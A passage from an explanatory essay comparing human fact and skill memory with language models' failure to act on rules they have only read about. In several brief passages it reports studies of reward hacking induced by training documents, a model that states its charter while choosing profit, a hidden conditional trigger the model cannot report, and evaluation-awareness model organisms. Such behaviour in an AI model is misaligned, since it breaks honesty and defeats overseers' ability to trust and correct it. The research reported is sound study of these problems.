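A second experiment used short profiles of teachers. In the demonstrations, 80% of teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women, or the other way round. Separate statements described an exception to this pattern in a country that the demonstrations left out, for example that nearly all teachers in Italy are women. The effect of these statements was 0.52 for GPT-3-175B and 1.46 for Llama-2 7B. If the demonstrations alone would give a 20% chance that a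 teacher is a woman, these effects would raise it to about 30% and 52%. If the model fully applied the statements, the chance should be about 90%.

Model size made surprisingly little difference. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 0.4 billion parameters, showed an effect of 0.31, and Llama-2 7B showed a larger effect than Llama-2 13B. Evidence that the statements were reliable also made little difference. When Meinke and Evans added statements that correctly described the demonstrated countries, the effect in GPT-3-175B rose only from 0.52 to 0.64. In the experiment on medical advice, adding such statements lowered the average, although the difference was well within the margin of error.

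These experiments also bear on whether a name only cues words. Meinke and Evans mostly measured the first word of the reply, so the model could not write a reminder first. They also varied the wording. The effect in GPT-3-175B was 0.35 when the statements used words such as "women" and never "female", and 0.31 when the test named a capital city in place of its country. Matching identical words can't explain these results, but an association between related words could, since "women" and "female" mean nearly the same thing.

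### Pangolin on GPT-4o

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, used Pangolin again with GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model from 2024. They trained it on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots, again with no examples of the behaviour. Then they showed it a conversation containing German text presented as its own earlier replies, and asked for its name. It said Pangolin at least 84% of the time, and the next most common chatbot name came up in fewer than 1% of cases.

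GPT-4o had therefore connected German text with a chatbot that it had been trained only on descriptions of. However, the trained model already said Pangolin 49% of the time when asked for its name without being shown any German replies. The method failed for the other two chatbots, Albatross and a new one called Axolotl, which prefers words that begin with a vowel, and it failed for all three in the smaller GPT-4o mini. The test also ran from behaviour to name, whereas replying as Pangolin requires going from name to behaviour.

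Imran and colleagues also trained GPT-4o in seven steps on replies with more and more words that begin with a vowel. The model already trained on descriptions of Axolotl reached 50% after four steps, while an ordinary GPT-4o needed all seven. A description may therefore make a behaviour easier to learn later, even if it doesn't produce the behaviour by itself. But the ordinary GPT-4o had not been trained on any chatbot descriptions, and Imran and colleagues acknowledge that this training also made replies shorter. The content of the Axolotl descriptions may therefore not fully explain the faster learning.

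### When the procedure itself is new

A model can already reply in German. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, removed that advantage by training models on the code of short, randomly generated arithmetic programs, then asking for a program's output on a particular number. The model has to carry out the steps without the code in the prompt, so knowing that the program exists, or even recognizing when to use it, doesn't help much.

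Models trained on the code alone had low or near-zero scores. They did better when they were first trained on the code of 100 other programs together with worked examples of running them. After that first stage, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B was trained on the code of the test programs without any examples, and it gave the right output 37% of the time. In some comparisons, training on a program's code helped as much as training on 100 examples of running it. The first stage seems to have taught the model how stored code relates to behaviour, which is close to what Anderson's general productions do for a person. The demonstrations of Oryx and the other extra chatbots may have done something similar for GPT-3.

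This is better evidence on the first prediction than the GPT-3 results, and it partly supports the prediction. Models gave more correct outputs when they could write out the intermediate steps than when they had to answer at once, much as a beginner succeeds by working slowly through remembered instructions. Larger models sometimes gave correct outputs without writing out the steps. But all the models were less reliable than when the code was in the prompt, and they needed the first stage of training, whereas Anderson's geometry students could start on the exercises straight after reading the page. Varied wording mattered again, since the method worked well only when Cook and colleagues introduced each program in several different ways.

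### From 300 paraphrases to millions of words

By 2026, researchers had turned the paraphrase result into a standard method. They use one language model to write large numbers of articles, reports and other documents that all assume some fact, then train another model to predict the text. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses this method to make Qwen3.5-27B insert a marker into its output. The recipe has 75 types of document per fact, 40 ideas per type and up to ten documents per idea. That makes 3,000 to 30,000 documents per fact, compared with the 300 sentences Berglund and colleagues used.

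Documents of this kind can also change more complicated behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents discussing whether Anthropic's model Claude tends to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how a task is scored. The documents contained no demonstrations of reward hacking, but training on them could make a model do it more or less often. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models were trained on documents about different sets of principles, then given the same fine-tuning, and they ended up with different values. This effect is stronger than any Meinke and Evans saw, although here the fine-tuning was compatible with both sets of principles and didn't conflict with the documents.

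It is less clear how far such effects reach. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. Models trained on more text about well-behaved AI behaved better, and some of the difference survived later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a March 2026 attempt to get the same effect in a model about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that act well and another on the same number about systems that act badly.

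On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the copies differed in the expected direction. In ordinary conversations the difference mostly disappeared, and on one test the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better. When the models acted as agents on tasks with many steps, their average scores weren't significantly different from each other or from those of a model trained on neither set. By contrast, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) presents evidence that documents are especially good at producing lasting changes in values, but its researchers lacked the computing power for a clean comparison with other kinds of training.

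None of these projects repeats the test with the seven chatbots, so there is no single figure for how far the gap has narrowed since 2023. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) come closest to providing one in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a charter of seven rules for choosing which ship to send on a trading voyage and trained models on up to a billion tokens of documents about it. They then demonstrated five of the rules, so the models could learn the other two only from the documents.

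The models learned the five demonstrated rules whether or not they had read about the charter. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model in the study at about 110 billion parameters, went from 19% without the documents to 53% with them. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google, went from 26% to 37%. These gains were partly due to examples of a model following the charter, which many of the documents included. When Baines and colleagues replaced the examples of the two rules with the same amount of description, the gains shrank in both models.

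A strong model can now act far more often than GPT-3 could on a rule it has only read about, but it still misses many of the cases where the rule applies. A person who had studied seven rules and practised five would sometimes forget the other two, but it would be odd for them to get every case right on the five and about half wrong on the others while still being able to state all seven.

Baines and colleagues found an even wider gap when training included a little contrary evidence. GLM-4.5-Air was first trained on text about the charter, then on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. If 164 of the training decisions instead favored profit over the charter, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still state the rules, and in conversation it still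 claimed to prefer them to profit about as often as before.

Reminding a model of a rule doesn't always make it follow the rule. In a related experiment, Baines and colleagues took a Gemma 4 model that had been trained by reinforcement learning on decisions that fitted both motives, and let it reason in writing before it chose a ship. It often used ideas from the charter to narrow down its options, and sometimes quoted the charter word for word, before picking the more profitable ship anyway. The first prediction depends on a model applying a rule once it has retrieved it, which this model often failed to do.

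## Where people and models store facts and skills

People seem to have separate memory systems, roughly one for facts and one for skills. Anderson's theory assumes this separation, with one memory for facts and another for productions. The best evidence for it comes from patients who lost one kind of memory and kept the other. A model that quotes a rule and then breaks it might seem to have a similar separation, with the rule stored in one place and whatever drives its behaviour in another.

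### Patients who learn without remembering

In 1953 a surgeon removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from a 27-year-old man, known as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. H.M. had far fewer seizures afterwards, but he could form almost no lasting memories of new events. *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) describes his condition 14 years after the operation. His IQ was 104 before the operation and 118 in 1962, and he understood complicated sentences and jokes. Yet after six months in a job that included tasks like mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard, he couldn't say what the work was or where he did it. In a card-sorting test, he changed his method whenever the examiner's responses called for it, but afterwards believed he had used the same method throughout.

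Brenda Milner asked H.M., who had amnesia, to trace the outline of a star while watching his hand in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember having seen the task before. Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993), in *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease*, found that patients with amnesia learned mirror tracing as well as healthy people and could apply the skill to a different pattern. H.M. still had the skill a year later. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 amnesic patients on rotor pursuit, a task in which a person tries to keep a pointer on a moving target, and all of them learned it normally.

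Cohen and Squire's 1980 mirror-reading experiment extended the finding to a skill that isn't mainly about movement. According to the review *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff’s Syndrome*, eight amnesic patients and six other people read aloud from cards that each showed three mirror-reversed nouns, on three consecutive days and again after 13 weeks. Half of the cards were repeated, and the patients got faster at reading both these and the new ones. Because they improved on words they hadn't practised, they must have learned something general about reading mirror writing.

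### What follows from the patients

These results show that someone can get better at a task without remembering the practice, but they don't by themselves establish that there are two memory stores. Remembering yesterday's events might just be harder than tracing a star, so any serious damage to a single memory system would affect memory for events first. To rule this out, researchers look for a double dissociation, in which another group of patients shows the opposite pattern. Knowlton, Mangels and Squire found one in people with Parkinson's disease, which damages a deeper part of the brain called the neostriatum. These patients remembered the training but had trouble with a kind of gradual learning, while amnesic patients managed the learning but couldn't remember the training. The researchers concluded that the two damaged regions support separate learning systems that work in parallel.

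The brain may have a separate system for gradual learning without storing skills separately from facts. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, point out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time he did the mirror task. He soon forgot them, but he had them in mind while tracing. They also cite an experiment in which Shumita Roy and Norman Park taught amnesic patients to use unfamiliar tools. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only when someone explained the tools again each day.

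Stanley and Krakauer conclude that the patients had kept only "motor acuity", the precision and smoothness of a movement. Skill in the ordinary sense also requires knowing what to do. Nobody would call a tennis player skilled if they had to be told what a racket is before every match.

The two systems are also not sharply separated. H.M. could draw an accurate floor plan of the bungalow he had moved into after his operation, so he could learn some facts given enough time. Another amnesic patient, L.S.J., lost a lot of factual knowledge, such as which artists made famous works. She kept facts connected with using her skills in art, music, aviation and driving, according to Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory*. That is hard to explain if the brain sorts knowledge strictly into facts and skills.

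H.M. acquired a skill but couldn't say that he had practised it. A model trained on the Pangolin sentence has the opposite problem, because it can describe what Pangolin does but fails to do it. So even if separate stores explain H.M.'s case, he isn't a human example of the failure that researchers report in models. He could, however, act on an instruction while he still had it in mind, much as GPT-3 could when the instruction was in its prompt.

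### One set of weights

Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For every token in its input, a transformer computes a list of numbers called a representation. Each layer adds information to the representations from the layer below, some of it drawn from other tokens. The model uses the top layer's output to predict the next token.

Next-token training adjusts the weights in every layer by the same rule, whether the text is a sentence about Pangolin or a page of German. It doesn't reserve some weights for facts and others for skills, and nobody has built anything like H.M.'s two memory systems into the model.

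Layers can still learn to do different work. They also run in a fixed order, so a model may work something out too late to use it. Suppose a model doesn't connect Latent AI with Pangolin until a late layer, but its knowledge of Pangolin's language is in a middle layer that has already run. Chain of thought gets around this, because the model writes down the first step and then runs through all its layers again.

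### Facts that a model recalls but can't combine

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, looked for a problem of this kind. They turned facts from a biomedical database and an academic one into questions and answers, then fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on them. Before this training, the models could answer at most 6% of the questions.

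In a task that Dai and colleagues call chaining, the model has to combine two facts it learned from separate training questions. For example, it learns which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3) and which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). It is then tested on which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo, a question that never appears in training. In a second task, intersection, the model has to find the answer that two facts share, such as the protein that carries two given drugs.

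They define two measures of the difference between recalling facts and using them:

accuracy gap = A(recall) − A(use), at the end of training

time lag = T(use) − T(recall)

A(recall) is the share of trained facts that the model can produce, and A(use) is the share of test questions it answers correctly. T(recall) is the number of passes through the training data before the model recalls the facts. T(use) is the number of passes before it begins a run of ten in which it always answers the test question correctly.

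To measure the lag, Dai and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model for each of 100 questions per task, using only the facts behind that question. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Qwen-2.5-1.5B took an average of 10.9 passes to memorize the facts for a chaining question and 16.9 to use them, a lag of six. After 30 passes it had memorized all the facts but answered only 33% of the chaining questions. The average for T(use) leaves out questions the model never mastered, so the lag understates the delay. When Dai and colleagues trained all of the model's weights, the lag fell to 2.3 passes and accuracy rose to 59%.

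Training on 1,000 facts at once produced a much wider gap. Qwen-2.5-1.5B recalled 99.8% of the facts but answered only 7.8% of the chaining questions correctly. Larger models did only a little better, and the best of the six, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 18.2%. Qwen-2.5-1.5B did far better on intersection questions, answering 79.3% correctly. Dai and colleagues say this is because the answer to an intersection question is often one the model has already learned to give.

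### Moving a representation between layers

A wrong answer doesn't reveal whether the model lacks the information or has it in a form it can't use. Dai and colleagues tried to distinguish these with a procedure they call self-patching:

1. Give the model a chaining question and save its representation of the starting term, such as "embryo", at one layer.
2. Give it the same question again. At a chosen layer, replace the representation of "embryo" with the saved one.
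3. Let the remaining layers finish the computation, and check the answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

Self-patching doesn't change the model's weights or add outside information. If moving a representation produces the right answer, the model apparently had the information it needed, but not at a layer where it could use it.

With the best pair of layers for each question, Qwen-2.5-1.5B's chaining score rose from 0.078 to 0.440. Scores at least doubled in all six models and on both databases. The most effective moves put a representation from an early or late layer into a middle one. Moving representations into the last layers didn't help.

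Dai and colleagues also ran the procedure throughout training on two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They looked at runs in which the model eventually learned to answer the chaining question. When the model had just memorized the facts, patching between some pair of layers already gave the full answer in 73% of these runs for Llama and 63% for Qwen, compared with only 12% and 5% without patching. With more training, patching worked between more pairs of layers, until the models could answer unaided.

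In the unsuccessful runs, this spread stopped too early. Dai and colleagues suggest that once a model recalls the facts, its training error is too small for training to change the weights much further.

They compared self-patching with two alternatives on chaining questions:

| Model | No help | Chain of thought | Representation from an unrelated question | Self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.078 | 0.132 | 0.150 | 0.440 |
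| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.114 | 0.288 | 0.184 | 0.542 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.124 | 0.390 | 0.194 | 0.504 |

The self-patching scores are upper limits, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, because they choose the layers with hindsight. Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 28 layers and therefore 784 layer pairs, and a question counts as solved if any pair works. Inserting a representation from an unrelated question nearly doubled the smallest model's score, so part of the improvement must come from disturbing the model in many ways and keeping the best result. This control always inserted the representation at the same layer it came from, which allowed only 28 attempts per question, so it might have scored higher with 784.

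Dai and colleagues found better evidence that the useful representations carry the memorized fact. They took the representation of the starting term from the simple training question and inserted it into the chaining question. In Qwen-2.5-3B, mostly the same pairs of layers worked as before (a correlation of 0.80). Moving early representations to later layers also helped, which extra computation can't explain because those representations skip layers. Extra computation could still explain why moving a representation from a late layer to a middle one helped, since it then passes through some layers twice.

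Chain of thought is closer to how a person would answer, by recalling the gene and then thinking of the drug. Its benefit grew with model size, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it tripled the score. That score may still be too low, because the model had one attempt at each question and Dai and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it lacked the label "Answer:". This may also be why chain of thought appeared to halve the model's score on intersection questions. The chaining results give some support to the prediction that a model can use what it has learned if it retrieves it first.

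### Training the middle layers

Dai and colleagues then built their diagnosis into training. While the model memorizes single facts, their method adds a penalty that pulls the starting term's representation at a middle layer towards its representation at a later one:

loss = prediction error + λ × (squared distance between the two representations / squared length of the later one)

λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty was applied to the layer halfway up the stack, with the layer three-quarters of the way up as the target.

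With λ = 1 and no patching, chaining accuracy rose from 0.085 to 0.166 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and from 0.096 to 0.187 in Qwen-2.5-3B. Two Llama models improved by about a fifth. All four still recalled about 98% of the facts, and none had trained on a chaining question. Applying the penalty to the words just before the starting term made no difference.

This is more convincing than the patching scores. Dai and colleagues picked the layers in a pilot on one model and kept the same relative positions for the other three, so hindsight had little influence on the choice. But the trained models got more than four in five chaining questions wrong, so misplaced representations may be only part of the problem.

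The experiment also does not compare a fact with a skill. Naming a gene and naming the drug that targets it both involve stating facts, and the model fails to combine them. The nearest equivalent among the chatbot tests is the two-document version of the Pangolin test, but even there the model has to change the language it writes in, not just name the right one. Dai and colleagues did not test whether moving a representation can make a model obey a rule.

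### When behaviour and description change together

In some cases, the same training changes both what a model does and what it can say about itself. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on several tasks from earlier research. In one, the model had to choose between two options, and training always rewarded the risky one without labelling it as risky. Afterwards, the model could report that it was inclined to take risks. In another, it learned the distances between cities and a place with a name like "City 12345", and could then say which real city this was.

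Wang and colleagues applied LoRA to a single layer so they could see exactly what the training added to that layer's output. The added vectors pointed in almost the same direction at every token they checked, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They then trained steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers added to a layer's output, and left the rest of the model unchanged. On the tasks about risk, cities and mathematical functions, the steering vectors did as well as LoRA or better.

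They suggest that the model already has a representation of a concept such as risk, which it uses for many purposes. Pushing the model towards that concept changes both its choices and its answers to questions about itself. When they trained the model to be cautious, many of the words its steering vector most resembled meant "caution" or something similar, in several languages. If they are right, the model doesn't learn a habit and then separately record a fact about it.

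H.M. improved at mirror drawing but did not remember practising it. Gemma learned from examples alone to take risks, and it could also report that it was inclined to take them. The parallel is imperfect because Gemma reported a tendency, not a memory of its training, but separate stores for facts and skills look unnecessary in this case.

Steering vectors are a less obvious explanation for Pangolin. Wang and colleagues trained on behaviour and tested descriptions, and a vector that links behaviour to descriptions may not work in reverse. A model should also answer in German only when it is playing Pangolin, so a constant push towards German would usually be wrong. In the experiments on cities and functions, Wang and colleagues trained vectors that they added only at the code name. The same might work for a chatbot's name, but they didn't try it.

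They had less success with behaviour that depended on a condition. They trained the model to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. The model learned to do this almost perfectly, but it could not report that it had such a trigger.

A model's behavior can also diverge from its statements later. In the trading experiment by Baines and colleagues, a small number of decisions that favored profit was enough to make GLM-4.5-Air largely stop following its charter, but its outputs still stated a preference for the charter. If a single vector had controlled both the behavior and the stated preference, the stated preference would have changed too.

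### Associations, sensible and arbitrary

An even simpler possibility is that training links two ideas and the model follows the link whether or not the conclusion is true. Huang, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* (NeurIPS 2025) that this explains both the correct conclusions models draw from new facts and some of the false ones.

Researchers fine-tuned five models on facts about invented people. The training data gave one fact about everybody, such as the city they lived in, and a second fact about a fifth of them, such as the language they spoke. The models then had to supply the second fact for everyone else. Some pairings were sensible, such as Paris with French, while others arbitrarily matched countries with programming languages, sports with kinds of music, or cities with the wrong languages. For example, if the people in France whose programming language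 appears in the data all use Java, a model may infer that Raul, who also lives in France, uses Java.

Huang and colleagues call this conclusion a hallucination. It could also be called a reasonable guess, since nothing in the training data contradicts it and a person who had seen only those examples might say the same.

Each model's score was the rank it gave the expected answer, with 0 for first place. On sensible pairings, every model averaged between 0.00 and 0.13. Scores on arbitrary pairings varied much more. When the cities were paired with the wrong languages, Gemma-2-9B averaged 0.19, Mistral-7B 2.10 and Qwen-2-7B 4.55. There were five languages, so a model that ranked them above all other answers, but in random order, would average 2. Most scores on the arbitrary pairings were better than that, but some only slightly. What a model has already learned about a city evidently affects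 how easily it picks up a new pairing.

Huang and colleagues also studied the effect in a transformer with a single layer. What this layer writes into a representation depends on the product of two matrices, W<sub>O</sub> and W<sub>V</sub>:

W<sub>OV</sub> = W<sub>O</sub>W<sub>V</sub><sup>T</sup>

The model could infer the second fact for new people when training adjusted the two matrices separately, but not when training adjusted their product directly, even though adjusting the product can reach every solution that separate matrices can represent. The results differ because training finds different solutions. With separate matrices, it tends towards a product with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values), which roughly means that the model reuses a few patterns for many facts. Living in Paris and speaking French then share a pattern, so when the model learns that someone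 new lives in Paris, it also infers that they speak French.

Such links form only if the training data gives both facts for enough people. Something similar may have happened in Berglund and colleagues' chatbot experiments, where training on three extra chatbots raised scores on the other seven. The match is loose, because many people shared each city in Huang and colleagues' data, while each chatbot had its own task. But if the model has learned only a link between "Pangolin" and German, it makes little sense to ask whether it stored a fact or a skill, because the same link could produce the word "German" after one prompt and a German sentence after another.

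### Knowledge with no immediate use

These links help little when nothing in the prompt triggers them. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that this is a general problem for models, and that people get around it with a kind of memory that models lack. Latent learning means learning information that doesn't help with the current task but may be useful later. The term comes from experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze. When experimenters later put them back hungry or thirsty, they hurried to the right place.

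Lampinen and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on 4,096 codebooks, each pairing 40 input symbols with output symbols. Some training documents listed a codebook's pairs, some used the codebook to encode a message, and some did both. For some codebooks, a few pairs appeared in the lists but never in an encoded message.

The model learned to recite these codebooks in full. It could encode new messages with the pairs it had practised. It could also use the unpractised pairs when the codebook was in the prompt, but otherwise its accuracy on messages that needed them was close to zero.

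This is a cleaner example of the gap between knowing and doing than Pangolin. The model had the description, could carry out the task and was told which codebook to use, but still couldn't apply the description to the task. It had practised encoding on thousands of codebooks, so a general lack of practice can't be the reason.

Lampinen and colleagues' explanation draws on the theory of complementary learning systems. In this theory, the hippocampus, which is in the region H.M.'s surgeon operated on, quickly stores individual experiences, while the outer layer of the brain slowly learns general patterns from many of them. People who recall a particular experience can use details that didn't matter at the time for a new purpose. A model's weights, by contrast, tend to keep information in the form that the training task required.

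To test this, Lampinen and colleagues put the relevant training document in the model's context, mixed with irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. The model could then encode messages with the unpractised pairs very well. Adding only irrelevant documents hardly helped, so the extra text wasn't responsible. They call the method oracle retrieval because the experimenters, who know the answer, make sure a useful document is there. A real system would have to find the right document itself and could fail, just as people often fail to recall the right experience.

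Retrieval also depended on the model's skill at using the retrieved documents. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the training documents that showed both a codebook and its use, the model scored only about 6% on the unpractised pairs, even when it was given the right document. Anderson's general productions play a similar role in people. In a version of the rats' maze, retrieval helped a simulated agent reach objects that it had passed but never had as a goal, though the agent remained much worse at reaching these than its usual goals.

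The evidence on brains only partly fits the theory. Lampinen and colleagues note that damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas prevents latent learning in some experiments but not in others. Their model also isn't much like H.M., since it could recite the codebook it failed to use. Such a model could in principle retrieve the codebook by writing it out first, but it would need to recognize that this was worth doing. That is easier when the prompt names the codebook than when the rule could apply to almost anything.

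Lampinen and colleagues discuss Pangolin as a possible counterexample, because some models did answer in German after training on descriptions alone. They suspect that a chain of associations from Latent AI to Pangolin to German was enough. They also note that success rates in such studies are usually low. In one of their own tests, a model without retrieval answered many questions about reversed relations when related facts gave strong hints, and did worse without those hints.

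Besides using retrieval, developers can add training text that spells out what a fact implies, but they then have to guess which uses of the fact will matter. Retrieving the original document postpones that decision until someone asks a question.

### What remains of the two stores

None of these experiments found separate stores for facts and skills inside a language model, but none included the test needed to settle the matter, a double dissociation. For Pangolin, disabling some weights would have to leave a model that answers in German but can't name Pangolin's language, and disabling others would have to leave a model that can name the language but no longer answers in it. Even that result would need careful interpretation, because a model must recognize the name "Pangolin" in both tests, and the damage might affect how it processes the question instead of what it has learned.

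The patients and the models both show that knowledge available for one purpose may be unavailable for another. This part of the two-store picture is worth keeping, but it doesn't require two stores. In the codebook experiment, the model learned the pairs it could recite and the pairs it could use through the same kind of training on the same weights. The difference was whether it had practised using the pairs in that form.

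The better-supported division in models is between the weights and the context. The closest human counterpart is the difference between what a person has learned and what they have in mind at the moment, and that difference applies to both facts and skills.

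## What practice changes and where it transfers

Lampinen and colleagues' model could recite pairs from a codebook, but it couldn't use the pairs it had only recited to encode messages. Human skills can also be narrow, and psychologists have measured how narrow they are.

### What counts as practice

A person practises a rule by applying it to new cases. In Anderson's theory, rereading the rule builds no productions.

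In next-token training, a model practises producing whatever text the training data contains. A model that sees the sentence about Pangolin a thousand times practises writing the word "German" after "The Pangolin chatbot answers in", but gets no practice at writing in German. Recalling the chatbot descriptions was close to what GPT-3 had practised, so it is unsurprising that it recalled them almost perfectly but seldom acted on them.

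Training on demonstrations is closer to human practice but still differs in two ways. First, when someone else wrote the training replies, the model predicts each token from correct preceding text, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. Second, the model can learn the behavior without using a description of it. A student who works through geometry exercises with the textbook's rule in mind is using the rule, and in ACT-R this use turns the rule into a production. A model trained to write German after the name "Pangolin" may learn the habit without using the description it read earlier. Reinforcement learning removes the first difference, because the model writes the whole answer itself, but not the second.

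### The power law of practice

People get faster with practice, quickly at first and then more slowly. Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, describe the improvement as a power law:

T = B × N<sup>−a</sup>

T is the time a person takes on trial number N, B is the time on the first trial, and a sets how fast the person improves. If B is 10 seconds and a is 0.4, the tenth trial takes about 4.0 seconds and the hundredth about 1.6. Each tenfold increase in practice cuts the time by 60%, so the first cut takes nine more trials and the second takes another ninety.

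In 2000, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort argued that an exponential curve fits individual learners better than the power law, which they said appears when researchers average people together. On an exponential curve, each trial removes the same share of the time that practice can still save, while on a power curve that share shrinks as practice continues.

Averaging people's learning curves can mislead. Suppose practice can save two people 8 seconds each. One halves the remaining time to be saved on every trial, and the other halves it every ten trials. Their average falls by three-quarters over the first ten trials, from 8 seconds to 2, but only by half over the next ten, from 2 to 1. The average slows down in the way a power law does, although neither person's curve does.

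Both curves assume that the largest gains come first. Evans, Brown and colleagues tested this assumption in *Refining the Law of Practice* and found that a delayed exponential, which starts slowly before the rapid gains, fitted best in most kinds of task. The shape of the human curve is therefore in dispute, which makes it a poor standard for judging models.

### Why loss curves are weak evidence

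Researchers usually track a model's progress by its loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. Loss typically drops steeply early in training and then flattens, much like a practice curve.

The two curves measure different things, since psychologists fit the power law to response times, while loss depends on the probability a model assigns to the correct token. A transformer passes every token through the same stack of layers, so it spends roughly the same computation per token whether or not the answer is familiar. Training makes the right answer more probable without making each token quicker to compute. Loss is also an average over many tokens, some of which the model learns early and some late, so it can flatten gradually whatever happens to any single item, as with the two people above.

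The third prediction, that gains start large and then shrink, is therefore a very weak test of whether models learn as people do. It would be more useful to compare how much a model has to write before it reaches a correct answer.

Researchers on second languages have a similar problem with people, as Suzuki, Maie and Hui (2025), in *Research timeline*, explain. A child who works out 5 × 4 by adding fours may simply learn to add faster, or may come to remember that the answer is 20. Norman Segalowitz proposed to tell mere speed-up from a change of method with the coefficient of variation:

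CV = standard deviation of a person's response times / their mean response time

If a child does the same additions by the same method in half the time, the mean and the standard deviation should both halve, so the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, stays the same. A falling CV suggests that the child has dropped some slow and variable step, but it can mislead while a learner is still acquiring the arithmetic facts. An experimenter can test a model for a change of method more directly by allowing it to write only the answer.

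### Eight weeks of an invented language

In *Beyond Explicit Rule Learning*, DeKeyser (1997) taught 61 people four grammar rules and 32 words of an artificial language. After passing tests on both, the learners practised at a computer for eight weeks. In comprehension practice they read a sentence and chose the matching picture, and in production practice they saw a picture and typed the sentence.

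Everyone learned the same rules and did the same amount of each kind of practice. The groups differed only in which rules they practised by comprehension and which by production, so a difference between the two skills could not come from one group having practised more or known the rules better.

The gains were highly specific to the skill practised. Someone who had practised a rule by reading did better at understanding sentences that used it than at writing them, and the reverse held for rules practised by writing. Error rates and response times fell sharply between the first two sessions and more slowly afterwards. DeKeyser took this pattern as support for the power law, but the finding about specificity doesn't depend on which curve is right.

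Unlike the participants in the sports experiment by Anderson and colleagues, DeKeyser's learners started with rules stated in words. They could have gone back to those rules when using the skill they hadn't practised, but they still did worse at it. In an equivalent test, researchers would teach a model the grammar in written text, check that it could state the rules, and then train it on some rules by reading and others by writing.

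Anderson's theory explains why practice might be this narrow. In *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (1989), Mark Singley and Anderson proposed that practice on one task helps with another to the extent that both use the same productions. They tested this with people learning text editors. People who had learned one line-by-line editor picked up a second quickly, even though its commands were different, because they planned their corrections in much the same way. Their practice helped less when they moved to a full-screen editor. On this view, reading a sentence and writing one use the same rule but share few productions.

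Nobody can list a language model's productions, so nobody can count how many of them two tasks share. Without that count in advance, researchers can explain any result afterwards by appealing to "shared elements". The theory still roughly predicts that a model should improve most on tasks that resemble its training tasks, but almost any theory of learning would predict that.

### The reversal curse

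The most extreme example of narrow learning in models involves plain facts. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3-175B on sentences about invented celebrities. For some, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For others, the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings that kept the same order. The model then answered questions in both orders:

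| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% figure is lower partly because the model had to match the exact wording, which is harder for a description than for a name. A person who can't recall a name will often recognise it, but in the reverse order GPT-3 gave the correct name no higher probability than a name picked at random from the training data.

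Berglund and colleagues tried adding other facts that appeared in both orders, enlarging the data from 3,000 documents to 40,000, and using models of different sizes, including one from the Llama family. None of these helped. But models could easily reverse the original sentence when it was in the prompt.

In a test on real people, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This result is harder to interpret, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained. People would probably show a gap too, since the name of an actor's mother is a poor clue to the actor.

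In a third experiment, which bears on whether models act on descriptions, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on instructions in one of two forms, "Answer <question> with <answer>" or "Answer with <answer> when you see <question>". A human reader would take both to mean the same thing. Each training set held 1,100 instructions, of which 1,000 came with a demonstration. For the 100 without one, models followed the first form more than 80% of the time and the second less than 7% of the time.

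So the word order of a description can determine whether it changes behaviour. The Pangolin sentence has the helpful order, in which the chatbot's name comes before its language. A model trained only on "German is the language used by Pangolin" might do worse.

### What later work found

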